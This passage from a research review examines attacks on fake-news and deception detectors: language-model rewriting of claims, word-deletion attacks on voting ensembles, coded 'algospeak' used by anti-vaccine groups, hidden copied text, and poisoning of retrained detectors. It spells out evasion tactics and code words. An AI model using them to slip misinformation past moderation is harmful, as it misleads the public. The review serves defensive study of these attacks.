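Language models let attackers adapt without editing word by word. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) describes an attack on systems that compare a claim with evidence they look up. One language-model agent rewrites the claim, and another improves the instructions for the next rewrite. The rewritten claim can make the system retrieve the wrong evidence or misread the right evidence. The paper argues that swapping single words is poorly suited to attacking such systems. A vote over vocabularies would not help much against this attack, because the system may already have retrieved the wrong evidence before a classifier compares it with the claim.

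Defenders usually respond by training on the new attacks. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists this among the main ways to counter misinformation written with language models, along with recognising machine-written text, learning features that stay the same across styles, and using several cooperating agents. BeamAttack's success against the adversarially trained RoBERTa shows that training on attacks has limits.

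A detector can also keep learning while in use. Zewe's *Helping AI Text Detectors Keep up With Changing Conditions* reports on a method that does this to detect machine-written text, not fake news. Once a company releases a detector, new programs soon appear that disguise machine-written text, and the company has to train the detector on their output. The new method adjusts the detector to incoming texts without needing labels for them. A commercial detector identified about 27% of disguised texts, while the new method was 93% accurate.

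For fake news, this would give an attacker less time to use what XARELLO learns. But if the detector learns from unlabelled posts, a propagandist may be able to steer what it learns by flooding the platform with suitable ones.

### A direct test of overlapping detectors

None of the experiments described so far tests a combination of overlapping fake-news detectors against an attacker who knows which words each detector reads. SHIELD's heads all read the whole text, XARELLO and MALCOM attacked single detectors, and Bogaert and colleagues did not combine their two detectors.

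With linear members, the direct test is fairly simple. Let zⱼ be 1 if the writer deletes word j and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of that word in detector i. If the detectors record only which words are present, the score of detector i after the deletions is

original scoreᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼxⱼzⱼ

The experimenters would look for the smallest number of deleted words that brings this score to zero or below for more than half of the detectors. Standard optimisation software can search for the exact minimum in an article of a few hundred words. For the three detectors at the start of this section, the minimum is two words, the same as for the original detector alone, so voting adds no protection against an informed attacker on that article.

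Running this calculation on every correctly flagged fake article would show what share escapes after 5, 10 or 20 deletions. Repeating it for a single detector with the full vocabulary, and for a detector that averages the members' weights, would show whether voting improves robustness. All the systems should flag the same share of real articles, since otherwise an ensemble could look robust merely because it calls more articles fake.

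The experimenters should then repeat the attack with attackers who know less. One would know the training data but not the subsets, another would see only the winning label, and a third would reuse deletions that worked on a surrogate classifier. Comparing their results with the exact minimum would show how much of the protection depends on secrecy. If most of it does, a platform would have to keep changing the subsets.

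If the test used only ISOT, it would mostly measure how many deletions it takes to hide a publisher's house style. A collection with true and false articles from the same publishers would be harder for every system and closer to the real problem. If the ensemble has neural members, the experimenters could not compute the exact minimum number of deletions, so they would need a search like BeamAttack's that can delete words and uses the votes of all the members. They would also have to exclude deletions that destroy the false claim.

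## Studies of readers and of deployed moderation

Only readers can judge whether an edited article still conveys its false claim, but most of the experiments so far used software that scores similarity in meaning. When researchers asked people instead, single-word edits did much worse than their success rates suggest, but full rewrites by a language model did well.

### What readers notice in edited texts

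Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text*, showed 378 people short reviews of films and businesses. Nine word-replacement attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-ATTACK, had altered some of the reviews, and each altered version had fooled a DistilBERT classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Participants saw altered and unaltered reviews one at a time and, for each, chose a label, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a human had written the text or a computer had altered it.

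| | Unaltered reviews | Altered reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers chose the correct label | 89% | 72% |
| Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | 21% | 60% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The paper calls an edit valid if readers still give the text its original label, and natural if they believe a human wrote it. Of the edits that fooled the classifier, 72% were valid and 40% were natural. The paper doesn't report how many were both, but the share must be between 12% and 40%.

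The attacks differed a lot in validity. Readers gave the correct label to 86% of TextFooler's edits, almost as often as for unaltered reviews. They did so for only 55% of the edits by BAE and Clare, which is close to chance. Like BERT-ATTACK, BAE and Clare choose words that fit the sentence, even if the words reverse its meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar mistakes don't make readers suspicious, which would help a writer who deletes words and leaves broken sentences. This conclusion may be wrong, because the questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar and the results look as if the analysis counted "yes" as a mistake. For example, BERT-ATTACK has the fewest mistakes when readers see the edited text alone and the most when they compare it with the original, while Clare has the reverse. If the answers were swapped, readers suspected 73% of the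 texts with mistakes and 45% of those without.

These figures probably overstate the problem for someone removing words from news. The reviews had at most 50 words, and a single adjective can be a review's whole message, which is less often true of news. The participants also knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, whereas someone scrolling through a news feed would not know this. And a human writer can repair a sentence after deleting a word.

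### People and language models as rewriters

Pfründer and colleagues compared people with a language model at rewriting whole statements. Their target was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, trained to separate true from invented stories about the writer's own life. Some storytellers described an event from the past six months, while others read a summary of such an event and made up a story to match. Because these were personal statements rather than news, the classifier had no publisher's house style to learn.

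Each attacker received one statement and had up to ten attempts to change its label, from deceptive to truthful or the reverse, by rewriting it. After each attempt, the attacker saw the classifier's label and confidence. Each rewrite had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. People produced 330 of these attack sequences, and Llama 3.3 produced another 330.

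The researchers discarded 52 of Llama's sequences because they contained rewrites that were too short, and the sequences of 37 people who failed attention checks. Then 349 raters judged whether the rewrites followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original story. They rated Llama's rewrites as highly as the originals but people's lower, so the researchers dropped the 70 with the lowest ratings. In earlier work on swapping single words, by contrast, people's edits remained valid more often than a program's. The summary is a loose standard, though, because a rewrite can lose an important detail and still fit the summary.

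| | People | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack sequences analysed | 223 | 278 |
| Classifier's AUC after the attacks | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Deceptive statements that passed as truthful | 53% | 91% |
| Truthful statements that passed as deceptive | 52% | 4% |

Before the attacks, the classifier's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.86 on the full test set. But the attackers only received statements that it had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, and its AUC on those must have been 1. The attacks therefore did more damage than a comparison with 0.86 suggests.

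People were the better attackers as measured by AUC, which combines success at making false texts look true and at making true texts look false. A propagandist needs only the first, and Llama was far better at it. Llama reached its best rewrite of a deceptive statement after 2.4 attempts on average, compared with 4.2 for people.

Even when the researchers asked Llama for a single paraphrase without telling it the goal or mentioning deception, 35% of the deceptive statements passed as truthful, compared with 54% on its first attempt in the main experiment. Some of these statements may have passed only because the researchers had picked ones with very high confidence, which tends to fall on any second measurement. Still, a single paraphrase requires no feedback from the classifier.

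Llama also changed the statements more than people did. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite can weaken many signs of deception at once. If so, paraphrasing can bypass a classifier's redundant cues, much as switching to newswire style does.

An earlier study of the same stories, *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), tested whether a rewrite that fools a classifier also fools readers. GPT-4o rewrote the invented stories in two ways. One version was aimed at a simple word-counting classifier, and GPT-4o was given the ten terms that most influenced its decisions, such as "ago", "recent" and "also". The other was aimed at human readers, who would judge each story by how detailed it was.

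| Invented stories | Classifier's AUC | Readers' AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Rewritten to fool readers | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Each kind of rewrite fooled only its target. The classifier caught 80% of the original invented stories but only 55% of the rewrites aimed at it. In a separate check, 244 raters found that both kinds of rewrite fitted the event summaries as well as the originals did.

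This is mildly encouraging for a platform that combines a classifier with human moderators, since the writer has to get past both. But Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test a rewrite aimed at both. The readers were only slightly better than chance on the original stories, and other participants, who judged truthfulness directly instead of rating detail, did no better than guessing. Rewriting a false story to fool the classifier may therefore not make ordinary readers much more likely to catch it.

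### Coded vocabulary on platforms

In the documented cases from real platforms, users mostly replaced words instead of deleting them. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes "algospeak" as vocabulary that people use to evade automated moderation, such as "unalive" for killing or suicide and "seggs" for sex. Algospeak is meant to be clear to as many people as possible and unclear only to the software, unlike an ordinary secret code.

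The best-known examples in misinformation come from groups opposed to Covid-19 vaccines. In July 2021, NBC News reported that some Facebook groups had renamed themselves "Dance Party" or "Dinner Party". According to an extract quoted by Gruber (2021), one group had more than 40,000 followers, and members' screenshots showed lists explaining the code. The Week's *How anti-vaccine groups are camouflaging themselves on Facebook* reports that "danced" meant "got the vaccine", "pizza" often meant Pfizer and "Moana" meant Moderna.

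Other users chose misspellings. Steinberg (2021), in *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation*, found "vachscene" and "wax seen" for "vaccine", and "Seedy Sea" for the CDC, the US public health agency. Hearing (2022) reported in Fortune that several groups were using a carrot emoji for "vaccine". The BBC's *Anti-vax groups use carrot emojis to hide Facebook posts* describes one group with more than 250,000 members whose rules included "Use code words for everything".

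Reporters could see the codes, the groups' rules and their membership figures, but it is much harder to tell whether the codes worked. One Instagram user wrote "vachscenes" to find out whether the platform would still attach its Covid-19 information label, and the post had no label eight days later. This is only an anecdote, because nobody posted the same text with the normal spelling for comparison.

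The carrot groups are stronger evidence. Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed them for breaking its misinformation rules, but only after the BBC had alerted it, so its own systems had either missed the posts or not acted on them. This doesn't show that the carrot protected the groups from removal, since weak enforcement may also let groups survive. Media Matters, a watchdog organisation, counted 79 active anti-vaccine groups with nearly 340,000 members and blamed Facebook's enforcement, but also noted that members often used code words.

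Moderation did catch some disguised spellings. Facebook flagged a post that spelled the vaccine brand Comirnaty as "Cominarty". After PolitiFact mentioned the spelling "c0vid", Twitter told Steinberg, who was writing for PolitiFact, that it was adding the spelling to its detection system. A Facebook spokesperson argued that coded language shows the rules are being enforced, because people wouldn't need it otherwise.

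The users in these cases were adapting to what they believed about the detectors, which did not require access to a detector's weights or scores. Moran, Grasso and Koltai (2022), in *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation*, found that the tactics of vaccine-opposed Instagram users included altering keywords. Kiowa County Press' *A researcher asked COVID anti-vaxxers how they avoid Facebook moderation* reports that anti-vaccine Facebook groups had begun "self-moderating", predicting what the automated tools would flag.

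Users can also adapt to moderation by moving their message out of the text. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how banning terms that promote eating disorders leads to spellings like "th!nsp0" for "thinspo", and how users also communicate through images and sounds. For example, pictures of deer and fawns can romanticise frailty, and a text detector would miss them however its vocabulary is divided.

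Writing "carrot" for "vaccine" replaces only one word, so overlapping detectors should still work well if the rest of the text is informative. But a short post about a relative who died after "the carrot" may contain nothing else that links it to vaccines. If a group also avoids "Covid" and "booster", it removes most of the other words that would reveal the topic.

Disguising words to evade detection can also make a message harder to understand. Rachel Moran, a misinformation researcher, told Steinberg that cryptic codes may limit how far misinformation spreads, although they can also strengthen the bond between those who understand them. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure the trade-off between evading detection and being understood. They disguised 20 false statements about Covid-19 in seven ways, changing about 10% to 50% of the words,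 which gave 700 versions. Seven language models then served as detectors, judging whether each version was misinformation, and as readers, trying to restore the disguised words.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, based on curves fitted to its answers. With five words changed, the statements were at the highest level of disguise in the test.

| Disguise | Words changed before half the statements pass | Words changed before half are unreadable |
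| --- | --- | --- |
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Sound-alike spellings | over 5 | over 5 |
| Swapped characters | over 5 | over 5 |

Code words got past the detector most easily, but they made statements unreadable to the model acting as a reader after even fewer changes. Sound-alike spellings and swapped characters stayed readable, but the detector mostly recognised them too. Another form of respelling worked slightly better for the evader, as half the statements passed the detector at 4.2 changed words and half became unreadable at 4.6. These estimates are rough, and the detection threshold for code words is 2.7 changed words in one table of the paper and 3.7 in another.

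Fillies and colleagues tested no human readers, and their models received each statement without any context. Members of a "Dance Party" group have a list of the code words, so they can follow posts that an outsider would not understand. The list would help a detector just as much if the platform had it. Fillies and colleagues also count a paraphrase as misunderstood unless the model recovers the original words almost exactly, though a reader can understand a paraphrase without recovering them.

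Successful evasion is hard to study because a code that works well draws no attention. Journalists learned about these codes from members, screenshots and researchers whom the groups had let in, so they mostly saw codes that someone was willing to explain. The platforms' own figures don't supply the missing evidence. In 2021, Facebook said it had removed 20 million pieces of Covid-19 misinformation and labelled more than 190 million pieces of Covid-19 content. Those totals don't show how many posts it missed, how many its software found without help from users or fact-checkers, or whether that software used a list of banned words or a trained classifier. Without such details, outsiders can't tell which kind of detector a code defeated.

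### Detectors that keep learning

A platform can respond to new wording by retraining its detector. *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019) tested this with about 158,500 articles that 48 publishers released over 40 weeks, from February to November 2018. A third of the publishers were mainstream, a third unreliable and a third strongly partisan. The researchers gave each article its publisher's label.

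Their detector was a random forest, so it was already an ensemble. It used 197 measurements, such as counts of quotations, punctuation marks and emotional words, instead of individual words. A version trained only on the first two weeks initially separated unreliable from mainstream news with an AUC of 0.94. Its AUC fell to 0.87 by the end of the 40 weeks, without any attack. For partisan news, it fell from 0.87 to 0.83. Weekly retraining raised the final AUC by up to 0.08 for unreliable news and 0.07 for partisan news.

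Horne and colleagues then simulated three attacks by the unreliable or partisan publishers, starting in April.

In the evasion attack, the publishers added sentences copied from mainstream articles to their own. The added text was between 0.1 and 1.5 times the length of the original article. A publisher could put it at the bottom of the page in the same colour as the background, so that readers would see only the original article while the detector would process both parts. This kind of edit doesn't change the article's meaning for readers, but a platform could counter it by analysing only the visible text.

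The fixed detector did worse as the publishers copied more text and as more of them took part. The paper shows these losses in graphs, without giving numbers. A detector retrained every week on the previous eight weeks of news also did worse at first, but returned to its original performance within weeks. About an eighth of its training articles came from the attack period after one week, and all of them did after eight weeks.

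Horne and colleagues think the retrained detector recovered by relying more on features that unreliable articles have, such as emotional language, than on mainstream features that those articles lack. That would make it robust to added text. But word removal deletes the features such a detector relies on, so the result is weak evidence that retraining would protect against word removal. The simulated publishers also kept using the same tactic after it stopped working, which an adaptive attacker would not do.

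In the poisoning attack, the publishers posted only mainstream-style news for up to eight weeks, hoping to teach the detector to flag real news. The AUC fell during the attack and recovered almost immediately afterwards. Most of the extra errors were poisoned articles that the detector labelled mainstream. Those labels were arguably correct, since the simulation had replaced the publishers' own articles with mainstream ones. The detector flagged few genuine mainstream articles, and the publishers had to stop spreading their own message during the attack.

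The blocking attack did the most harm to the retrained detector. Publishers prevented it from collecting their articles for training, while users could still share them. Performance didn't change for eight weeks, then fell sharply once the last old examples had dropped out of the training data. The publisher with the most articles could cause a large loss on its own. Keeping older examples longer would help, as would adding similar publishers.

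Ensembles can also be retrained in parts. Horne and colleagues tested a forest of decision trees in which they checked every tree each week, gave less weight to those that made mistakes, and replaced the worst with new ones. This method adapted slightly more slowly than retraining the whole forest but needed much less computing. A platform could maintain overlapping detectors in the same way, replacing those whose words no longer separate fake news from real.

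This depends on getting correct labels quickly. In the experiment, labeling took almost no work because any article from a listed publisher counted as unreliable, even if its author had disguised it well. But a platform with such a list could flag the publisher directly. It needs a text detector mainly for unrated publishers and for posts by individual users, where someone has to read and label new examples. When Horne and colleagues left ten publishers out of the training data, the initial AUC on those publishers averaged 0.86 but varied widely with the choice of publishers. They did not repeat the attacks in that setting.

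Until the platform gets new labels and retrains, the old detector classifies everything written in the new style. If moderators don't recognise a code, they may label coded posts as harmless, and retraining would then train the detector to let them through. Meta could have trained a detector on the carrot posts, but only after someone had worked out what the carrot meant.
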